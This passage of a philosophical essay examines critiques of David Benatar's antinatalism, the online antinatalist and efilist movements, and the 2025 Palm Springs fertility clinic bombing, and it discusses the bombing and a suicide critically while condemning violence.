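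Benatar replied that this shows only that his view leads to pro-mortalism when combined with Epicurus's. He added that very few people agree with Epicurus, and that if Epicurus were right, killing someone would not be bad for the victim. Sullivan-Bissett answered that very few people agree with Benatar either, and that he doesn't accept this as evidence against his view. This is a fair reply, but Benatar is still right about the logic, because someone who believes, as most people do, that death is bad for the person who dies can accept the asymmetry without becoming a pro-mortalist.

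His claim that life is very bad causes him more trouble. In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, Leak (2026) grants that death can deprive people of good things but argues that we must also count the bad things it spares them. Leak imagines someone who has a nice meal once a week and walks on hot coals the rest of the time. Death would deprive this person of the meals, but it would hardly be a loss on balance. Leak concludes that if ordinary lives are as bad as Benatar says, death is good for most people, perhaps everyone.

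Benatar can answer that some lives are worth continuing even though they were not worth starting. He also thinks that overrating your life can make it somewhat better. In Leak's example, the rest of someone's life is worth −20 units, but a cheerful outlook adds 30, so the total is 10 and the life is worth continuing. Leak thinks few people, if any, are close enough to the threshold for optimism to make their lives worth continuing. Sullivan-Bissett points out that if optimism improves lives this much, it might also make them worth starting. Benatar needs it to raise lives above the threshold for continuing them but not above the higher threshold for starting them.

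His other defence is that annihilation is bad in itself, apart from any good things a person loses. Leak tests this with the philosopher Frances Kamm's thought experiment about Limbo Man, who can postpone his death by spending part of his life in a coma that adds nothing good to it. He may prefer this simply to put off the end, but a slightly better life that ended sooner would be the sensible choice. Leak infers that annihilation matters less than deprivation. The inference is weak because Limbo Man dies in both cases, so his choice shows how much the timing of annihilation matters rather than how bad annihilation is.

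Benatar may therefore be able to avoid pro-mortalism, but the worse he says life is, the worse annihilation must be to explain why people should go on living. Treating annihilation as very bad at least fits his antinatalism, because everyone who comes into existence will die. Leak quotes the poet al-Ma'arri, who gave death as a reason to have no children: "Refrain from procreation, for its consequence is death".

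### The last generation

Benatar admits that even a voluntary extinction would probably be miserable for the last people. In a passage of his 2006 book that Kenton Engel quoted in Quillette, he describes a society with no younger people to grow crops, run hospitals and homes for the aged, or bury the dead. Some people see this as a reason to keep having children, which Benatar regards as the Ponzi scheme he spoke of in Sydney. He told Farsight that we would have to keep producing "new generations of sufferers" to spare existing people the hardship of having no successors.

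A commenter on Quiggin's post, steven t johnson, defended much the same arrangement, arguing that children keep civilisation going when their parents are old, and that any business partnership carries the same risk that some will fail to do their part. But children can't agree to the deal as business partners do. Benatar also thinks all life on Earth is certain to end, in which case having children can only postpone the last generation. The Ponzi comparison is unfair in another way, though. Later investors in a Ponzi scheme lose their money, whereas later generations inherit medicines, houses and knowledge, and most of them are glad to be alive. The comparison is persuasive only to someone who already thinks that those generations' lives are bad.

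Engel called the logic of Benatar's argument exquisite but complained that Benatar treats the final people as statistical units. He argued that with fewer doctors, farmers and engineers, poor people would face collapse much sooner than rich people. He asked whether white South Africans under apartheid would have shared the burden fairly, and noted that the words "poverty" and "race" appear only twice each in the book's 237 pages. Engel is right that Benatar's account of the last generation leaves out who would suffer most, which matters because the argument is about suffering.

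But Engel also concluded that extinction would cause so much suffering that it would defeat its own purpose. To show this, he would have to compare the suffering of the last people with that of all the generations who would otherwise have followed. He dismissed this comparison because nobody would exist to receive the benefit. Harris makes the same objection to the asymmetry. It applies equally to having a single child, yet Engel called the case against having one undeniable.

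Benatar's book discusses a gradual phase-out, in which each generation has fewer children than the last, so that the decline is less brutal. He allowed that creating some new people might be acceptable if the aim was to phase humanity out. This is a significant concession, because those children would suffer partly for the benefit of older people, as in the Ponzi scheme, although a phase-out is meant to end.

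He doesn't expect any of this to happen soon. He told Farsight that it would be naive to think everybody will act on his view, and advised people to pay attention to the interests of those who will exist anyway. He considers it delusional to expect a future without suffering, but thinks we can do a great deal to reduce suffering now. The interviewer saw no conflict with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of helping others. An antinatalist could work with a longtermist to prevent a pandemic, which would harm people already alive and children who will be born anyway. They would disagree about a project whose only purpose was to ensure that more generations exist.

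## How the public and the antinatalist movement responded

Benatar has described receiving both abuse, most of it online, and letters from readers who already held his view and had thought they were alone in it. Neither is much evidence of how persuasive he is, since by his account most of the people who abuse him haven't read him, and the letter-writers agreed with him beforehand. But the letters help explain why a movement formed once antinatalists could find each other on the internet.

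### Reviewers who had not read the book

Benatar's University of Cape Town page lists well over a hundred reviews, articles and interviews. He complains there that book reviewers "ordinarily review with impunity", because reviews are not peer-reviewed and authors seldom get to respond, so he posts his own replies. He wrote detailed replies to his academic critics until there were too many to answer. He answers popular critics in a sentence, if at all.

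In January 2008, the editors of *The New Criterion*, an American cultural magazine, wrote about Benatar's book while admitting that they hadn't read it. Benatar called this "stunning arrogance". The magazine printed his response in April, along with the editors' reply, and he has posted another response that it didn't print. He says the same answer applies to the many people online who "simply parrot what other non-readers of the book have surmised". In *A Defense of David Benatar Against a Scurrilous Attack*, Vallicella sided with him against the magazine but rejected his views, arguing that philosophers should follow arguments even to conclusions that make people extremely uncomfortable.

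When the hosts of *Very Bad Wizards* returned to the subject in March 2019, Benatar noted that the "two guys who still haven't read the book" were at it again, "one of them with greater confidence than the other". He described the hosts of another podcast as "uninformed but self-assured (and self-assuring)". These notes are funny, and it is fair to mock people who review a book they haven't read, but a newcomer can't learn from the notes what the hosts got wrong. He writes only that an article in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* contains serious misrepresentations. His joking disclaimer about suicide is more useful because it corrects the mistake. He is hardly trying to control what people read about him, since he also links to many hostile pieces, a wikiHow guide to living as an antinatalist, and songs by a Norwegian hip-hop musician.

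### The charge of depression

In their 2017 conversation, Sam Harris told Benatar about an acquaintance who had been suicidal, which raised the suspicion that antinatalism is a symptom of depression. Benatar replied that a person may come to the view by looking at the suffering in the world rather than at their own unhappiness.

In her 2012 book *Why Have Children?*, the philosopher Christine Overall criticised Benatar at length. In a later interview, quoted in Häyry and Sukenick's *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (2024), she said that his argument from the depth and variety of suffering had become more convincing to her "on a visceral level". Yet at seventy-two she could not bring herself to regret her two children, or to think that they had been wrong to have children of their own. One of Benatar's former students wrote in Aish, a Jewish online magazine,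 that he didn't come across as "a sad sack sort of chap".

Häyry and Sukenick are antinatalists themselves, but they concede more to the charge than Benatar does. They think arguments from the poor quality of life convince only people who already find existence bleak. They also suspect the poet al-Ma'arri, whom smallpox blinded at four, drew partly on bitterness about his own fate.

Mood matters more to some of Benatar's premises than to others. A critic can test the asymmetry against examples without knowing anything about the person who proposed it. It is harder to check whether an ordinary life contains more bad than good, because somebody has to weigh a bad back against a happy marriage, and a depressed or cheerful person may weigh them wrongly.

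### The movement online

The Exploring Antinatalism Podcast grew out of a group on the chat service Discord in early 2020, and soon became mostly the work of one host, Amanda Sukenick. Benatar gave it an interview that March. It has since released more than 130 episodes, and its guests have included both supporters and opponents of antinatalism. According to its introduction, antinatalists share a core idea, but their other beliefs "can be wildly different".

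Benatar has kept up the connection, for instance in a 2025 conversation with Matti Häyry, which Sukenick released as *We have to talk about marzipAN* (the capitals presumably stand for antinatalism). In 2020, Antinatalism International released an animation titled "David Benatar: Antinatalism in a nutshell".

Much of the movement's activity has been on Reddit and YouTube. By August 2019 the website Refinery29 was calling antinatalism a popular Reddit movement. On YouTube, activists argue about the Big Red Button, a thought experiment in which pressing a button makes the world disappear. Häyry and Sukenick report that philosophers disappoint the activists by explaining which moral theories would require them to press the button but refusing to say whether they would press it.

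People who would press it are often efilists, who favour an end to all sentient life. Häyry and Sukenick date efilism to 2011, and its best-known advocate is a YouTuber called Inmendham. Lawrence Anton, another antinatalist with a YouTube following, wants the movement to be "anti-procreation rather than pro-extinction". He accepts that extinction would very likely follow if everyone stopped having children, but it isn't his goal. He would even be content for people to take an immortality serum, as long as it was voluntary and reversible and they had no children.

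Benatar's position is between Anton's and the efilists'. Unlike Anton, he openly agrees with the efilists that a world without sentient life would be better. His antinatalism also includes animals, so it does not fit the distinction in *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025), an article for the national-security site Lawfare, which describes efilism as extending antinatalism from humans to all sentient beings. He disagrees with efilists about what anyone may do to beings that already exist. Pressing the button would kill billions of people who want to live, whereas Benatar only asks people not to have children and wants the law to leave them free to have them.

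He made the same distinction when The Ethics Centre asked him about ecofascists, who regard humanity as a virus on the natural world and would force it into extinction. Benatar said this troubled him no more than the Nazis' opposition to smoking should trouble other opponents of smoking. Some antinatalists agree with the "eco" part of ecofascism, he said, but they are not committed to the "fascism" part and should oppose it. The smoking comparison is imperfect, because opposition to smoking was incidental to Nazism, while an end to humanity is central to ecofascism as the interviewer described it. But his distinction still holds. Ecofascists are dangerous because they are willing to use force, and believing that procreation is wrong does not commit anyone to that.

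### Häyry and Sukenick's alternative

Häyry and Sukenick doubt that Benatar's best-known argument, the asymmetry, is much use to activists. They call it "incomprehensible", the claim that all lives are bad "unconvincing", and the argument that nobody consents to being born "complicated". Their complaints are about persuasion, since Häyry and Sukenick say they accept all the usual defences of antinatalism. They wanted a reason that an artist or activist could explain to other people.

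Häyry and Sukenick begin with a principle about frustrated needs. Other things being equal, they hold, it is wrong to cause or contribute to severe pain, deep anguish or a hopeless sense of helplessness, whether deliberately or through negligence. Parents can reply that their child is unlikely to have a life like that. Häyry and Sukenick answer that the parents are considering only one generation. Their children may have children, who may have children, and sooner or later one of these descendants will have a truly miserable life.

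If each life has a chance *p* of being miserable, and the chances are independent, then the chance of at least one miserable life among *n* descendants is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in a thousand, a number invented for illustration, a single child would be very unlikely to have a miserable life, but the chance of at least one such life would be about 63% among 1,000 descendants and over 99% among 5,000.

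Häyry and Sukenick compare the unlucky descendant to the child in Ursula Le Guin's 1973 story about Omelas, a town whose perfect happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and darkness. Citizens who learn about the child can only stay or walk away, but Häyry and Sukenick argue that parents create an Omelas of their own.

The comparison is vivid but inexact, because the happiness of Omelas depends on the child's suffering, whereas a miserable great-great-grandchild does nothing to make the rest of the family happy. The argument also spreads blame very widely. If contributing to a chain of births is enough to make someone blameworthy, a person who introduces two friends, hoping that they will marry and have children, has also helped to create an Omelas child.

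Parents might hope that their descendants will stop having children in time. Häyry and Sukenick think that this only passes the burden on. They quote Danny Shine, who became an antinatalist after having children. He tells his children that he doesn't want grandchildren, and says that telling them is "like throwing water on the fire of hope". Häyry and Sukenick argue that parents who say nothing will bring up their children to see reproduction as what gives life meaning. In their view, this violates a child's right to an open future, because the lesson is much harder to shake off than French or piano lessons. They probably overestimate how hard it is to shake off, since many people whose parents hoped for grandchildren have decided against having children.

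Häyry and Sukenick's case has one clear advantage over Benatar's. The people it describes as wronged exist or will exist: the miserable descendant, and the child whose parents narrow its choices. Häyry and Sukenick therefore don't have to explain how the absence of pain can be good for a person who never exists. But their conclusion is weaker. Benatar holds that even the happiest child is harmed by coming into existence. Under Häyry and Sukenick's argument from future generations, a couple would have done little wrong if they had one happy child and the line ended there.

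The two also disagree about wild animals. Sukenick, for efilist reasons, would like them to go extinct as well, while Häyry would leave their fate to the animals themselves. Near the end of their book, they imagine that humanity has decided to stop reproducing and list thirteen ways it might proceed, from mass infertility to an antinatalist religion. One entry concerns exceptional individuals who, in the present world, "could be militants, even saboteurs or terrorists". They have misgivings about such people and say that their own premises commit them to rational persuasion, since forcing antinatalism on others would violate the freedom they accuse parents of violating.

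### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. KFF Health News' *Authorities Say Alleged Calif. IVF Clinic Bomber Was Critical Of Procreation* reported that no patients were at the clinic that day and that, according to the FBI, all the embryos were saved. The authorities called the attack terrorism and said that his writings seemed to show antinatalist views. An FBI spokesperson said investigators believed antinatalism had motivated him (Washington Times, 2025).

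In the manifesto attributed to him, he called himself a pro-mortalist. The security professionals' association ASIS International found that he had also cited abolitionist veganism, which opposes all human use of animals, and negative utilitarianism, which tells people to minimise suffering rather than maximise pleasure. The extremism scholar Brian Levin pointed out that the antinatalist movement he had linked to explicitly condemns violence. The Intercept reported that the day after the bombing, even Inmendham, whose videos he had recommended, posted one denouncing it.

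Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, an article for the extremism research network GNET, found that several prominent efilists had justified violence, played it down or directly advocated it, and that calls for violence often targeted pregnant women. Reddit's now-banned efilist forum had rules against violent speech, but Pozzoli suspects that the moderators adopted them partly to comply with Reddit's own rules. Not all efilists see themselves as violent. Still, efilism differs from Benatar's view in a way relevant to violence, because someone who thinks that all sentient life should end has a reason to regard other people's survival as part of the problem.

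Benatar commented on the attack in the essay *On Being Misinterpreted*. He began with a student who had garbled the saying that my right to swing my arm ends at the tip of your nose, writing instead that it ends at the tips of my own fingers. Benatar wrote that the mistake was amusing in an exam but would be very unfunny if anyone acted on it. He complained that the press, like the terrorist, had misconstrued antinatalism, and had given it more prominence than pro-mortalism, which he considered much more relevant to the attack.

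The complaint is fair about the first official statements and about columns such as one by Laura Hollis, whose headline called antinatalism a "destructive ideology that must be eradicated". It is less fair about some other coverage. Two days after the attack, Baxter (2025) asked about efilism in *Was ‘efilism’ the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?*, and Baumgartner's article distinguishes antinatalism, efilism and pro-mortalism, though not quite accurately.

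Benatar also denied being a utilitarian and wrote that his arguments don't presuppose any particular ethical theory. He rejected the claim that antinatalism is nihilistic, because antinatalists think it matters a great deal not to inflict harm, while nihilists think nothing matters morally. He added that Bartkus had also rejected nihilism and had values, though many of them were wrong.

He opposed killing people both because death is a harm and because killing violates their right to decide for themselves when continuing to live has become the greater harm. The second reason matters more here, because a terrorist might accept that death is a harm and claim to be preventing larger ones. If people have this right, killing them is wrong even when it would reduce the total amount of suffering.

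### Whether to discuss it at all

Some people conclude from such cases that nobody should voice the view. Benatar replied that people can distort any idea, however benign, and that if this were a reason for silence, no one could express any ideas. Christians sometimes kill abortion providers, and vegans sometimes turn violent, but this is no reason to stop advocating Christianity or veganism. He is right that antinatalism doesn't justify a bombing without some further premise about the use of force, though he doesn't address the possibility that some ideas are easier to distort than others. Still, silence from philosophers would do little good, because the lonely readers who now write to him would still find the efilist videos and would be less likely to find his arguments against violence.

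Piller (2022), a philosopher at the University of York, had already raised a narrower objection in *Benatar’s Anti-Natalism*. He is happy to debate whether existence is a harm, and thinks Benatar's argument for this is invalid. But he objects to discussing how to put the conclusion into practice by working out how best to end all life. He would be embarrassed if his parents or children found out he had been at such a discussion.

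In 2009 the philosopher Sami Pihlström argued that Benatar's view was too far outside human morality even to be worth serious disagreement, which came close to ruling it out of discussion. Piller doesn't want to put any conclusion off limits, and he replies that philosophers are supposed to challenge deeply held beliefs. But he also rejects the view that our attitudes count for nothing unless we can defend them with arguments. If an admirer of Zeno, the ancient Greek who argued that motion is impossible, excuses himself from meetings because he can't get there, his colleagues may laugh at him without first refuting Zeno. Piller thinks people who find life marvellous may likewise disapprove of plans to end it without first refuting Benatar. He recommends raised eyebrows and a shake of the head rather than outrage.

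This is a reasonable response to enthusiasts for the Big Red Button, but it is harder to apply to Benatar, who discusses a gradual phase-out largely because the last generation would suffer without one. Kenton Engel made the opposite complaint, that Benatar had said too little about those people, and the two criticisms can hardly both be right. Piller also describes Benatar as wishing for a world without plants, although Benatar's argument covers only sentient beings.

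Piller mentions the case of Jiwoon Hwang, who edited the first issue of an antinatalist magazine. Hwang applied Benatar's asymmetry to the future lives of people who already exist, and concluded that it is always better to cease to exist. He took his own life at 23, though this does not show that the argument caused his death. His case is a good reason for anyone who presents antinatalism to the public to explain seriously, each time, why it does not follow that the living should die.

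Like Piller, David DeGrazia rejects Benatar's conclusion, but he reacted in the opposite way, praising Benatar's "intellectual honesty and courage". Piller quotes this praise and admits that his own objection has force only for people who share his attitude to life, and that others may see that attitude as dogmatism.
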